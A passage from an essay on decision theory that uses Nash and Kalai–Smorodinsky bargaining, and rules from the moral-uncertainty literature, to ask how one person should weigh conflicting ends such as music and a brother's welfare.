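The egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity, so no party ever loses when the feasible set grows. A party can lose under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If the school abolished its ballot and offered Ana a guaranteed place, her brother's welfare under that rule would fall from 37.0 to 28.6. The egalitarian rule gives up scale invariance to achieve strong monotonicity. Its result doesn't depend on where each party's zero is set, because it uses gains from the disagreement point, but it does require a unit of one party's gain to be comparable with a unit of the other's.

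It can also be wasteful. Suppose Ana could raise her brother's welfare to 30 at most, and could achieve 60 for her music while doing so. The point (30, 30) has the largest equal gains, although (60, 30) is better for her music and no worse for him. One remedy is to maximise the smallest gain first, and then, among the options that tie, the next smallest. Ana's actual frontier always slopes downwards, so the problem doesn't arise for her.

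### The rules on Ana's case

The next table compares these rules with the unweighted sum. The third column gives the result after Ana doubles the numbers on her brother's scale, converted back to the original units.

| Rule | Ana's case | Brother's scale doubled | Music limited to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | (100, 0) | (40, 40) | (60, 26.7) |
| Nash | (50, 33.3) | (50, 33.3) | (50, 33.3) |
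| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (57.1, 28.6) | (57.1, 28.6) | (44.4, 37.0) |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | (57.1, 28.6) | (40, 40) |

Only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same when the units change. Doubling the scale moves the egalitarian solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky one, because each end can then gain at most 100, so equal gains are equal fractions of the maximum. The sum's result changes in the last column, but this doesn't violate contraction consistency, because moving away for certain is no longer possible.

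The bargaining rules also handle the option of throwing away her brother's medicine better than equal ranges did. As long as the disagreement point stays at (0, 0), that option does not change the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian solution, because it would leave her brother worse off than at that point. Selling the medicine to buy a better instrument does not change them either.

The Nash solution is scale invariant but still depends on attitudes to risk, because these affect more than the zero and unit of a scale. If Ana becomes more cautious about her music, so that dividing her time is worth 70 to it instead of 40, the Nash solution becomes (70, 40). She gives up her one-sixth chance of moving away and divides her time for certain. The old lottery is worth 75 to her music on the new scale, so the change leaves her music worse off by that scale and her brother better off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky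 solution shifts in the same direction, with her chance of moving away falling from two-sevenths to one-eleventh.

Kıbrıs shows the same effect in a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The country prefers a high tariff on imports from the Union, which prefers a low one. If neither is averse to risk, both rules set the tariff halfway between the extremes. If the country becomes averse to risk, its tariff falls to a third of the maximum under the Nash solution and 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

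This is plausible as a prediction about people, since a negotiator who fears failure will settle for less, but it is a strange way to treat an end. Ana might be cautious about her music because it matters so much to her, and the rule would give it less because of that caution.

### Shapley's link between sums and bargains

The weighted sum and the Nash solution are more closely related than Ana's results suggest. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Lloyd Shapley distinguished two reasons for comparing people's utilities in a negotiation, which are to maximize the total and to share the gains equally. He proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if it achieves both under the same scaling of the utilities.

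For Ana, choosing a scale means choosing r, the rate of exchange between her ends.

| r | Largest weighted total | Equal weighted gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 0) | (40, 40) |
| 1.5 | Every point from (40, 40) to (100, 0) | (50, 33.3) |
| 2 | (40, 40) | (57.1, 28.6) |

At r = 1, maximising the sum of the gains and equalising them lead to opposite recommendations. At r = 2, which gives both ends the same range, maximising the sum means dividing her time, while equalising the gains gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two aims agree only at r = 1.5, where the Nash solution meets both. Music gains 50, her brother's 33⅓ units are also worth 50, and the total of 100 is the highest feasible.

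Nash's proof rescales the units of utility so that his solution gives each of the two ends a gain of 1. The gains are then equal, and their total is the largest possible, since no feasible point has a total above 2. Rachmilevitch credits Shapley with proving that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always reconciles equal gains with the largest total in this way.

This doesn't mean Ana can replace bargaining with a sum. When r is 1.5, the Nash solution ties with other points for the highest sum, and the requirement of equal gains singles it out. If her frontier were a smooth curve instead of a bent line, a sum with the right weights would select the Nash solution alone.

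Even then, the weights wouldn't measure how much she cares about each end, because they depend on her options. If Ana could also take the part-time post worth (70, 25), the Nash solution would be (60, 30) and the matching value of r would be 2, although her concern for her brother would be the same. She also can't treat the rule as an ordinary preference. Peitler and Schlag point out that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution comes from maximising a preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

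Shapley's result implies that with two parties the Nash solution always lies between the sum and the egalitarian solution. Ana's music gets 50 under the Nash solution, between 40 with equal gains and 100 with the sum. Rachmilevitch notes a similar 1982 result by Cao for parties whose utilities have the same range. For Ana, the sum then gives music 40 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 57.1, and the Nash solution is again in between.

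Rachmilevitch shows that with three parties the Nash solution isn't always a compromise between adding gains and equalising them, so a person with three or more ends can't assume that it is. In a version of his example, Ana has one free day to divide between three ends. The whole day would be worth 12 units to her music, 6 to her brother's welfare or 2 to her friendships, and each gain is proportional to the time spent. Maximising the total gain gives the whole day to music. Equalising the gains gives each end 1⅓ units, which requires spending two-thirds of the day on her friendships. The Nash solution gives each end a third of the day, so her brother gains 2 units, more than under either of the other rules.

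### Bargaining as a description of choice

Some economists use bargaining between parts of a person to explain what people choose, not to advise them. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) use it to explain two well-known experimental patterns. Suppose that apartments A and B cost the same, but A is closer to work and B is near better schools. People tend to split about equally between options like these. If a third apartment, C, is worse than A in both respects but still closer to work than B, most people choose A, which is called the attraction effect. If C is instead even closer to work than A but has even worse schools, A becomes the middle option and most people again choose it, which is called the compromise effect. In de Clippel and Eliaz's model, each criterion gives an apartment one point for every available apartment that it ranks lower, and the person chooses the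 apartment whose lower score is highest. With only A and B available, both have a lower score of 0. In both cases, adding C raises A's lower score to 1, while B's and C's are 0. Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, this rule uses only rankings. Under it, Ana would divide her time even if that were worth only (1, 1). In *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2018) study families whose members share everything the family receives, and note that such a family can also represent one person who sees the options in several ways. They prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, goods can be divided among such families without waste, so that every member likes the family's share at least as much as an equal share, and no family's members all prefer what another family has. Their proofs assume that families combine their members' preferences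 by Nash bargaining or by giving priority to the worst-off member, but the result holds even if real families or people don't decide in this way.

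## Who bargains inside one agent, and what happens if they do not agree?

A bargaining solution takes three things as given: the parties, how much bargaining power each has, and what each gets if they don't agree. All three can be identified when an employer bargains with a trade union, but none of them is clear for the conflicting ends in Ana's mind. She could count her ends in several ways, and nothing shows how much power each one has. Her ends also can't separate from each other, so it isn't clear what each would get without an agreement.

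### Credences as shares

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the parties are moral theories the agent is unsure about. Her credence in each theory, or how likely she thinks it is to be true, determines its share. If she has 75 per cent credence in one theory and 25 per cent in another, their shares are therefore set before the bargaining starts.

Ana, by contrast, is sure that she wants both her music and her brother's welfare for their own sake. That certainty doesn't determine their relative weights, so she needs another source for them.

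She could look at how she already spends her time. Suppose each end gains in proportion to the hours she gives it. The weighted Nash solution then gives each end a fraction of her time equal to its exponent. If she spends two free evenings in three on music and is content with that, exponents of 2/3 and 1/3 fit what she does. But they are right only if the pattern reflects a considered balance and not just habit.

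She could also judge directly how much say each end should have. But if she can do that, she may also be able to judge what one end is worth in terms of the other, and then she can use a weighted sum. Bargaining removes the need for a common unit, but she still needs some view about how much each end matters.

The shares matter less when a good compromise is available. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash solution is the middle option for any share between 0.3 and 0.7, so a rough idea of the shares is enough. Ana's compromise is worse for her music, and she divides her time for certain only if music's share is between 0.2 and 0.4. If she couldn't divide her time at all, she would have to choose between staying and moving by a lottery, and the chance of moving would equal music's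 share.

### Three candidates for the disagreement point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that bargaining between moral theories is a metaphor, and that there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They propose choosing the disagreement point that makes the model give satisfactory answers. Their candidates are the worst outcome for each party, a lottery that gives each party its favourite option with a probability equal to its share, and an outside default such as doing nothing.

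With equal shares, these are the results for Ana, if her outside default is a life of drifting at home that does nothing for her music and a little for her brother:

| Disagreement point | Its value | Nash solution | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for each end | (0, 0) | (50, 33.3) | Takes a 17% chance of moving away, and otherwise divides her time |
| Even lottery over favourites | (50, 25) | (56.3, 29.2) | Takes a 27% chance of moving away, and otherwise divides her time |
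| Drifting at home | (0, 20) | (40, 40) | Divides her time |

The worst-outcome point combines the lowest score each end could get, even if no single option is that bad for both. It therefore depends on options that nobody would take. If Ana could throw away her brother's medicine, an option worth (0, −150), the disagreement point would fall to that point. Even moving away would then count as a gain of 150 for her brother, and the Nash solution would be to move away with certainty.

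Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's own example is Abdullah, who awards charitable grants. He divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. The applications are worth the following to the two theories:

| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
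| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine research is not a serious contender on either theory, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide as if he had never received the application. But suppose his credences are equal and he sets the disagreement point at each theory's worst outcome among all the applications. Including the migraine research then changes the Nash solution from eradicating the disease to giving out cash, because it makes disagreement much worse according to the theory that counts all creatures, which weakens that theory's bargaining position.

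Their remedy is to calculate the worst outcomes only from options on the Pareto frontier. This works for Abdullah, but for Ana it has the same weakness it had with equal ranges, because selling the medicine to buy a better instrument, worth (101, −150), is on the frontier.

A terrible option has no effect on the lottery over favourites unless it is some party's favourite. But selling the medicine would be the favourite of Ana's music, by one unit, so the even lottery would be worth (50.5, −50) and she would again move away for certain.

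### Does a person have a real default?

An outside default at least seems to be a fact about Ana. If she never makes up her mind, offers lapse, habits carry on and she ends up with some kind of life. It is harder to see why that life should affect how she ought to divide things between her ends.

Doing nothing may be the best option for one of the ends. If doing nothing means staying home, the disagreement point is (0, 50). No other option is as good for her brother, so the Nash solution is to stay home. If she already lived away, doing nothing would be worth (100, 0), and the solution would be to stay away. Her starting point would determine the outcome, as it did when each subagent had a veto.

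Habits raise a different difficulty, because Ana can change them. Suppose that when she is undecided she absent-mindedly practises scales instead of keeping her brother company, so that her default changes from (0, 20) to (20, 0). The Nash solution then moves from (40, 40) to (60, 26.7), although she cares about both ends exactly as much as before. If she knew the rule, she could favour music just by making a habit of practising scales when undecided.

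Weakness of will looks more like a breakdown of negotiations. Ana might resolve to stay home, come to resent it, and end up neglecting both her brother and her music. This is probably the closest equivalent to one end withdrawing from the bargain. But if she can foresee this outcome, staying home was never worth 50 to her brother, and that number should be lower. Her resentment changes what she can achieve by each choice, which is a reason to redraw the feasible set but not to move the disagreement point. And if she spends her undecided evenings watching television because she badly needs rest, then rest may be a further end that should be included in the bargain.

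The most serious objection is that a bad default weakens the party it hurts most. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very little credence can still get its favourite option when the disagreement point is disastrous for the main theory and only slightly bad for the minor one. For example, if music had only 1 per cent of the power but Ana's default were (0, −7,000), the Nash solution would be to move away. As with caution about risk, this may predict how people bargain, but it makes little sense for ends. If neglect would be a catastrophe for her brother, that seems to be a reason to give his welfare more weight.

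Treutlein faces a similar problem with agents in separate parts of a large universe. They can't communicate, so they have to settle on a compromise without bargaining. One possible default is that each agent pursues its own values in its own part of the universe. Another is Nash's 1953 threat point, where each party chooses what it would do if bargaining broke down in order to strengthen its position. Treutlein shows that this can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values, and he doubts that coercion should matter where nobody makes explicit threats. Ana's ends make no threats, so the threat point suits her case even less.

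A more attractive default is for each party to pursue its own values, but Ana would first have to divide up what she has, because her ends share one body and one bank account. Treutlein's agents don't have this problem because each controls a different place.

### Giving each party something to spend

Several philosophers propose treating one agent as a group of subagents who bargain with each other. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines dividing a person's money and time among subagents, each committed to one moral theory, in proportion to her credence in the theories. The subagents can spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. If they make no deal, each spends its own share, so the division also determines the disagreement point.

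Charitable giving is the main motivation for bargaining. In one of Plant's cases, a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory that gives priority to preventing human extinction and 40 per cent in one that gives priority to relieving poverty. Many people think she should split her money, but maximising a weighted sum rarely leads to a split. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) considers a donor with 60 per cent credence that a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming pills as on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent credence in the reverse. If the two theories' scales are comparable, every dollar has a higher expected value when spent on deworming, so she should give all her money to deworming. If each theory controls its own share of the money, she gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens.

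If disagreement leads to a lottery over the theories' favourite options, bargaining can produce the same split as giving each theory its own share of the money, but it doesn't always. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, the weighted Nash solution with the lottery as the disagreement point gives health 60 per cent of the money. If the health theory is risk-averse, its share falls to about half, because the Nash solution gives less to a more risk-averse party. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money for being cautious. Under his approach, the health theory keeps its 60 per cent because it owns that share from the start.

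Ownership also makes trade possible. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is torn equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If each theory is allotted half of her savings and the money goes to the charity that theory ranks highest, one half pays for fertility treatment, the other pays for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories rank spending everything on bed nets against malaria above this outcome, by 3 to 0 on the scales in the example. With the cancelling donations as the default, the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

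Parties can also trade time for money, or influence now for influence later. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend now and 100 later. The first theory places most value on something she can buy only now, and the second on something she can buy only later. If she splits the money equally between the theories both times, the result is worth 750 units of value under each theory. If she spends all the money now according to the first theory and all of it later according to the second, the result is worth 1,100 under each. Ana could similarly give music most of her time before an important audition and her brother most of it while he recovers from an operation.

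### When the resources won't divide

Many choices don't involve dividing a budget. Plant considers a diner who slightly prefers meat but has 40 per cent credence that eating it is seriously wrong and 60 per cent that it is permissible. Serving her 60 per cent of a meat dish would be a poor compromise, because it would still be seriously wrong on one theory and bring only a small benefit on the other. A lottery would also ignore this difference in stakes. Plant proposes a deal over time, in which the diner orders the salad now and follows the more permissive theory on some later choice.

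He also considers whether the stronger theory could overpower the weaker one. He replies that the weaker theory would then refuse to cooperate later, so the stronger one does better to compromise. This reply depends on the metaphor. If Ana ignores her brother's welfare this month, her concern for him can't retaliate by refusing to cooperate next month. She may feel guilty, but whether she trades fairly between her ends is up to her. Plant himself notes that adjusting the metaphor can change the outcome.

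Kaczmarek and colleagues settle indivisible choices by a lottery in which each party's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in its theory. The parties can make a deal before the draw. In their example, a flood has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent has equal credence in two theories, one on which all the animals have the same moral status and one on which a canary's life is worth a quarter as much as a giraffe's.

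| Choice | Equal status | Unequal status |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. An even lottery between the two theories' top-ranked options has an expected value of 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8 respectively, so it is better than the lottery on both theories. It is also the Nash bargaining solution.

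Tickets work less well when no deal is possible. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence that he should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent credence that this would violate the man's rights. There is nothing to trade here, so the choice is left to the lottery, and he has a 10 per cent chance of having to push. One of the article's three authors finds this plausible, while another finds it wildly unattractive. The article therefore offers a second version, in which the agent does whatever the lottery was most likely to select, so he never pushes the man. But this version gives up proportional influence when the parties can't agree.

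The result for Ana depends on how she describes her choice. If she treats her time as the resource, the default may be that each end uses half of it. That gives (40, 40), which is already on the frontier, so no trade could benefit both ends and she divides her time. If she treats her three options as indivisible, the default is the even lottery over favourites, and the Nash solution is (56.3, 29.2). She then has a 27 per cent chance of moving away, unless she adopts the second version, under which she divides her time because that is the likelier result.

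Lloyd also replaces the Nash solution with a rule that doesn't need von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Each party first accepts only its favourite among the deals that are on the frontier and no worse for anyone than the default. The parties then move down their rankings at the same rate, accepting more deals, until there is one they all accept. If Ana had only her three original options, this rule, like de Clippel and Eliaz's, would have her divide her time even if that were worth only (1, 1).

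### Do ends need equal budgets?

The resource approach takes no account of how much is at stake overall, which suits theories better than ends. If a person moves her credence from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times as much, Lloyd's approach doesn't change what she should do. He replies that comparing the size of stakes across theories makes no sense. Ana can't say this as easily about her ends. If her brother falls ill and she comes to care about his welfare far more than she did, she can notice the change, but a fixed budget wouldn't reflect it. She would have to revise the shares, and without credences the approach gives her no method for doing so.

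The other is that ends need very different amounts. If a tidy desk were one of Ana's final ends and had a third of her evenings, it would need only one of them. In a similar case discussed by Kaczmarek and colleagues, George is confident in a common-sense morality that permits him either to buy his dream car or to give the money away, but he has some credence in a view that requires him to give it. The common-sense theory is indifferent about how its share of the money is used, so they allow George to spend that share on the car. They consider this an advantage because a small credence in a demanding morality then doesn't take over his life. But George wants the car for reasons outside both theories. If Ana has listed all her ends, nothing outside the list could justify leaving the desk's spare evenings empty when she could spend them on music. For ends, the approach should therefore require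 a party to give up whatever it can't use.

### Counting the parties

Under the weighted Nash solution, the result is the same whether Ana lists music once or splits its exponent between two identical entries. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. Dividing resources among the parties is also clone independent, since two copies of a party would pool their budgets and spend them as one. So is a lottery over favourites, because the copies' chances add up to the original chance.

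Other rules fail, such as following the single most likely theory. Lloyd considers someone with 1 per cent credence in each of 98 theories that all recommend the same option, and 2 per cent in another theory that ranks it last. Under this rule she follows the 2 per cent theory, and so chooses the option that she is 98 per cent sure is the worst.

Clone independence covers only exact copies. Parties that want the same kind of thing in different circumstances are not exact copies, and counting them separately can change the result a lot.

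Suppose a person wants both to save the world and to play video games, with two-thirds of the power behind saving the world and one-third behind the games. She is equally likely to be in any of five kinds of world. An hour's work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on up to five times as much in world 5. Before she learns which world she is in, she decides how much of her time to spend working in each.

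If p₁ is the fraction of her time that she works in world 1, and so on up to p₅, the two parties' gains are in proportion to

S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ for saving the world, and

L = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) for leisure.

Since saving the world has twice the bargaining power, the weighted Nash solution maximises S² × L. If she works only in worlds 3, 4 and 5, this is 12² × 2 = 288. Working in world 2 as well would give 14² × 1 = 196, and working only in worlds 4 and 5 would give 9² × 3 = 243. Splitting her time within a world doesn't help, so she works all the time in worlds 3 to 5 and plays all the time in worlds 1 and 2.

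This bargain treats leisure in one world as a full substitute for leisure in another. But the part of her that wants to play may want to play in the world she is actually in, and take no comfort from games in a world that never came about. To represent this, replace the single leisure party with five, one for each kind of world. Each has a fifteenth of the power, so together they still have a third. The rule now maximises

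S¹⁰ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

At the best point, if she works at all in a world, a little more work there must add as much to the product by raising S as it takes away by reducing her leisure in that world. The fraction of her time left for leisure is therefore S/10 in world 1, S/20 in world 2, S/30 in world 3, and so on. Solving these equations gives S = 10, so she spends all of her time on leisure in world 1, half in world 2, a third in world 3, a quarter in world 4 and a fifth in world 5.

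| Fraction of time spent working | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leisure party | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five local leisure parties | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

The total power behind leisure is the same in both rows. In the second row, no world from 3 to 5 loses all its leisure for the sake of games elsewhere, but there is less effective work, since S falls from 12 to 10.

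The second row looks balanced partly because of the numbers chosen. If work in world 5 did 100 times as much good as in world 1, instead of five times, then with five local leisure parties she would play all the time in worlds 1 to 4 and work 91 per cent of the time in world 5.

A wish for leisure in every world also may not need to count as five parties. A single party could produce a similar spread if it valued the first hour of games in each world more than the last. Both descriptions fit the remark that she would rather have some leisure whatever happens, but they can lead to different bargains. Ana faces this choice whenever she plans under uncertainty. If a brilliant career in the future where the music school admits her would make up for having no music in the future where it doesn't, she can treat music as one party. If it wouldn't, she has to decide whether she is being cautious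 about one end or has two separate ends.

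## Can an agent whose ends bargain still choose consistently?

However Ana counts the parties, a bargaining rule can rank a gamble between two options above both of them, which a weighted sum never does. Expected utility theory treats such a ranking as inconsistent, and most of the case against using bargaining within one agent starts from this inconsistency.

### A preference for tossing a coin

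Suppose Ana must either stay home, worth (0, 50), or move away, worth (100, 0). Her ends have equal power, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). The product of the gains is 0 for either option. A fair coin toss between them is worth (50, 25), which gives a product of 1,250, so the Nash solution is to toss the coin.

This violates the independence axiom. Moving away and staying home have the same product, so moving away is at least as good as staying home. By independence, that ranking must still hold when Ana mixes each option with a third, which can be moving away itself. Mixing moving away with itself changes nothing, and mixing staying home with moving away gives the coin toss. Moving away should therefore be at least as good as the toss, but the toss has the higher product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who give this argument, note that independence is about preferences, whereas the Nash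 solution only picks options from a set, so they read "at least as good" as "permissible to choose when these are the two options".

They object to the kind of compromise the rule favours, not to the violation itself, because any rule that differs from maximising an expected total has to break one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so the rule favours options that give every end a reasonable amount. But it applies the logarithm to each end's expected gain, so it treats a moderate gain for certain the same as an even chance of twice as much or nothing.

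Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is unsure whether money does far more good when he spends it on poverty or on animal welfare. If the good done rises in proportion to the money spent, and the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, the Nash solution allows James to split his donation. It equally allows him to toss a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, that wish is poor evidence for the Nash solution.

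A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* gave a more extreme case, in which someone needs both food and water and can have either 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin between the two larger offers gives an average of 500 units of each, so its expected score is higher for both ends than that of the 100-unit offer, but the person soon dies of hunger or thirst. The Nash solution favours the toss, and a weighted sum favours one of the larger offers. The natural reply is that food and water are only means to survival, which should replace them on the list of final ends.

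### Different options, different weights

The Nash solution can also reverse a strict preference. Suppose there is an even chance that Ana's orchestra will send her abroad for several years, which would be worth (100, 0). She has no say in this. If she isn't sent, she can take a full-time job near home, worth (60, 40), or a part-time one, worth (40, 50).

| When Ana decides | Full-time job | Part-time job |
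|---|---|---|
| After learning that she isn't going abroad | (60, 40), product 2,400 | (40, 50), product 2,000 |
| Before she knows | (80, 20), product 1,600 | (70, 25), product 1,750 |

The second row includes the even chance of going abroad. A lottery between the two jobs doesn't have a higher product than the better job in either row. Ana takes the full-time job if she waits for the news, but chooses the part-time one if she plans ahead. This is because the chance of going abroad is already so good for her music that the rule gives more to her brother's welfare if she doesn't go.

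A weighted sum can't switch in this way. Let r be the value of one unit of her brother's welfare, measured in units of music. The full-time job is 20 units better for Ana's music and 10 units worse for her brother, so it has the higher sum whenever r is below 2. The chance of going abroad adds the same amount to both plans, so it doesn't affect which is better. Ana's choice in the first row requires an r of at most 2, and her choice in the second requires an r of at least 2. If r is exactly 2, the two jobs tie in both rows.

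Wei Dai's objection to Stiennon is based on cases like this. Stiennon's theorem shows that any Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum. Wei Dai thinks of a decision procedure as a function that takes a set of feasible options and returns one of them. Such a procedure can return a Pareto-optimal option from every set without maximising the same weighted sum each time, because the weights that fit one set may not fit the next. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are procedures of this kind. If Ana only wants to avoid waste in each decision, she doesn't yet have a reason to adopt fixed weights.

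### Two choices, together or apart

She may have a reason if she faces more than one decision. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. On common-sense morality, letting two die is much better and helping the homeless is slightly better.

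| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The first number in each pair is for the utilitarian theory. If Jenny bargains over both choices together, with the disagreement point at (−10, −10), the Nash solution is (9, 9). She lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, so she follows each theory on the choice where it has more at stake.

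Now suppose she treats each choice as a separate bargain, with each theory's worse option as its disagreement point. Each bargain has only two options, one favoured by each theory, so the Nash solution is a fair coin toss, however unequal the stakes. The two tosses make all four outcomes equally likely. The average of these outcomes is (0, 0), which is worse than (9, 9) on both theories.

A sum with equal weights doesn't have this problem. Killing one person gains 1 unit on the first theory and loses 19 on the second, so Jenny lets two die. Giving the money to reduce extinction risk gains 19 on the first and loses 1 on the second, so she does that. She gets (9, 9) whether she considers the choices together or separately, and any ratio of weights between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1 gives the same result. But the weights have to stay fixed across choices, because rescaling both theories to run from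 0 to 1 within each choice would make both choices ties.

Bargaining over everything at once would be the obvious remedy, but nobody can use a model that large. Decision theorists call a model that includes everything relevant a grand world and a model of a single decision a small world. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the grand world is the most fundamental model, but a practical rule has to give roughly the same answers in smaller ones, and there is no privileged way to divide a life into them. Ana's decision might cover this evening, this year or the rest of her career, and the Nash solution may treat her ends differently in each case.

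*Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* gives a partial answer. It considers parties who settle several issues one at a time, with no agreement taking effect until all the issues are settled. Under this rule, the Nash solution gives the same result as it would if they bargained over all the issues at once. It is the only solution that does so and also satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a weak form of monotonicity. So Jenny could make her choices one at a time without waste if she kept the first open until she had settled the second. Ana can do this when she plans a week, but not when she must answer one job offer before she knows what the next will be.

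### Bargaining before or after the news

Ana's two jobs show that when she bargains can matter, as well as how many choices she includes. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how the outcome of a social choice rule depends on whether people apply it before or after an uncertainty is resolved. His rules select a point from every feasible set that is convex and comprehensive. A set is comprehensive if, whenever it contains a point, it also contains every point that gives nobody more.

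Suppose that chance will decide which of two feasible sets the parties face. They can agree on a plan for both now, or wait and choose from whichever one they get. A rule is linear if both methods give every party the same expected utility. It is concave if planning ahead never gives any party less than waiting would. Myerson proved two theorems:

1. If a rule is linear and Pareto optimal, it is utilitarian, which here means that it maximises a sum with fixed weights.
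2. If a rule is concave, Pareto optimal and contraction consistent, it is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

The Nash solution is Pareto optimal and contraction consistent, but neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it can't be concave. Ana's jobs are an example. If she waits, she ends up with (100, 0) or (60, 40), for an average of (80, 20). If she plans ahead, she gets (70, 25). Planning ahead gives her music 10 units less and her brother 5 more, so a later bargain is better for her music and an earlier one is better for her brother.

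The egalitarian rule's recommendations also depend on timing, but planning ahead never makes any party worse off. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of Jenny's two choices she faces. If she waits and then equalises the gains over each theory's worse option, each theory gains 0.95 units. If she plans ahead, she can let two die in one case and reduce extinction risk in the other, and each theory gains 9.5 units on average.

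A dispute about timing could stop people from ever starting to bargain. Ana doesn't face that danger, but she could favour either end just by choosing when to think about the question. Myerson's theorems don't show that this is irrational, since someone could reject both linearity and concavity. But the rules that satisfy concavity need a rate of exchange between the ends, which the Nash solution let her do without.

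In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum, because of how it treats gambles and because its results depend on how the agent divides up her choices. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it is somewhat better at preventing a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes from determining a decision. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they say it is an open question which approach is superior.

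### Keeping to an agreement

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, accepts that bargaining violates independence and thinks the axiom is at fault. In his example, a married couple are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston if these were the only possibilities, because Bob's preference is stronger. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, since Bob already expects to do well from the agreement. Independence requires them to choose Boston over Atlanta here too, because the chance of California is the same whichever city they choose as the alternative.

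The usual objection to such preferences is that someone could exploit them. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job. If the couple now prefer Boston, they will pay a small fee to change their destination, though they could have chosen Boston for free at the start. Garrabrant replies that they won't pay, because they don't want to change. Their agreement was fair when they made it, and they still regard it as binding. He thinks this applies even if they never discussed the alternative to California, because they can work out what they would have agreed to and do that.

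This is a good reply to the threat of exploitation, provided that the couple can keep to their plan. Ana could likewise plan to take the part-time job and then take it, even though the full-time one has the higher product once she knows she isn't going abroad. Nobody could then charge her for switching. This shows only that she can violate independence safely, and she still needs a reason to violate it.

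Garrabrant's reason is fairness, but his example is an odd fit. Bob misses the job in California, and because he might have got it, he also has to give up Boston. If fairness were about how people's lives actually go, the couple would compensate him for his bad luck. Ana's music is in the same position, because it loses its best prospect when the orchestra doesn't send her abroad, and then the plan gives it the worse of the two jobs.

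Some critics think the couple don't violate independence, because we can include the missed job in the description of the outcome. Living in Atlanta after Bob missed out on California is then a different outcome from living there when he never had the chance, and a single utility function can rank them differently. In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, one commenter similarly argued that someone who gives the last sweet to Alice or Bob can value a fair toss by treating "Alice got it by a toss" as a different outcome from "Alice got it because I chose her". But Stiennon's argument for weighted sums requires a coin toss between two policies to score exactly halfway between them on every value, which may not hold if one of the values depends on whether there was a toss. Redescribing the outcomes can therefore preserve independence while weakening an important argument for adopting a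 weighted sum.

### Ngo's cake and the problem of trust

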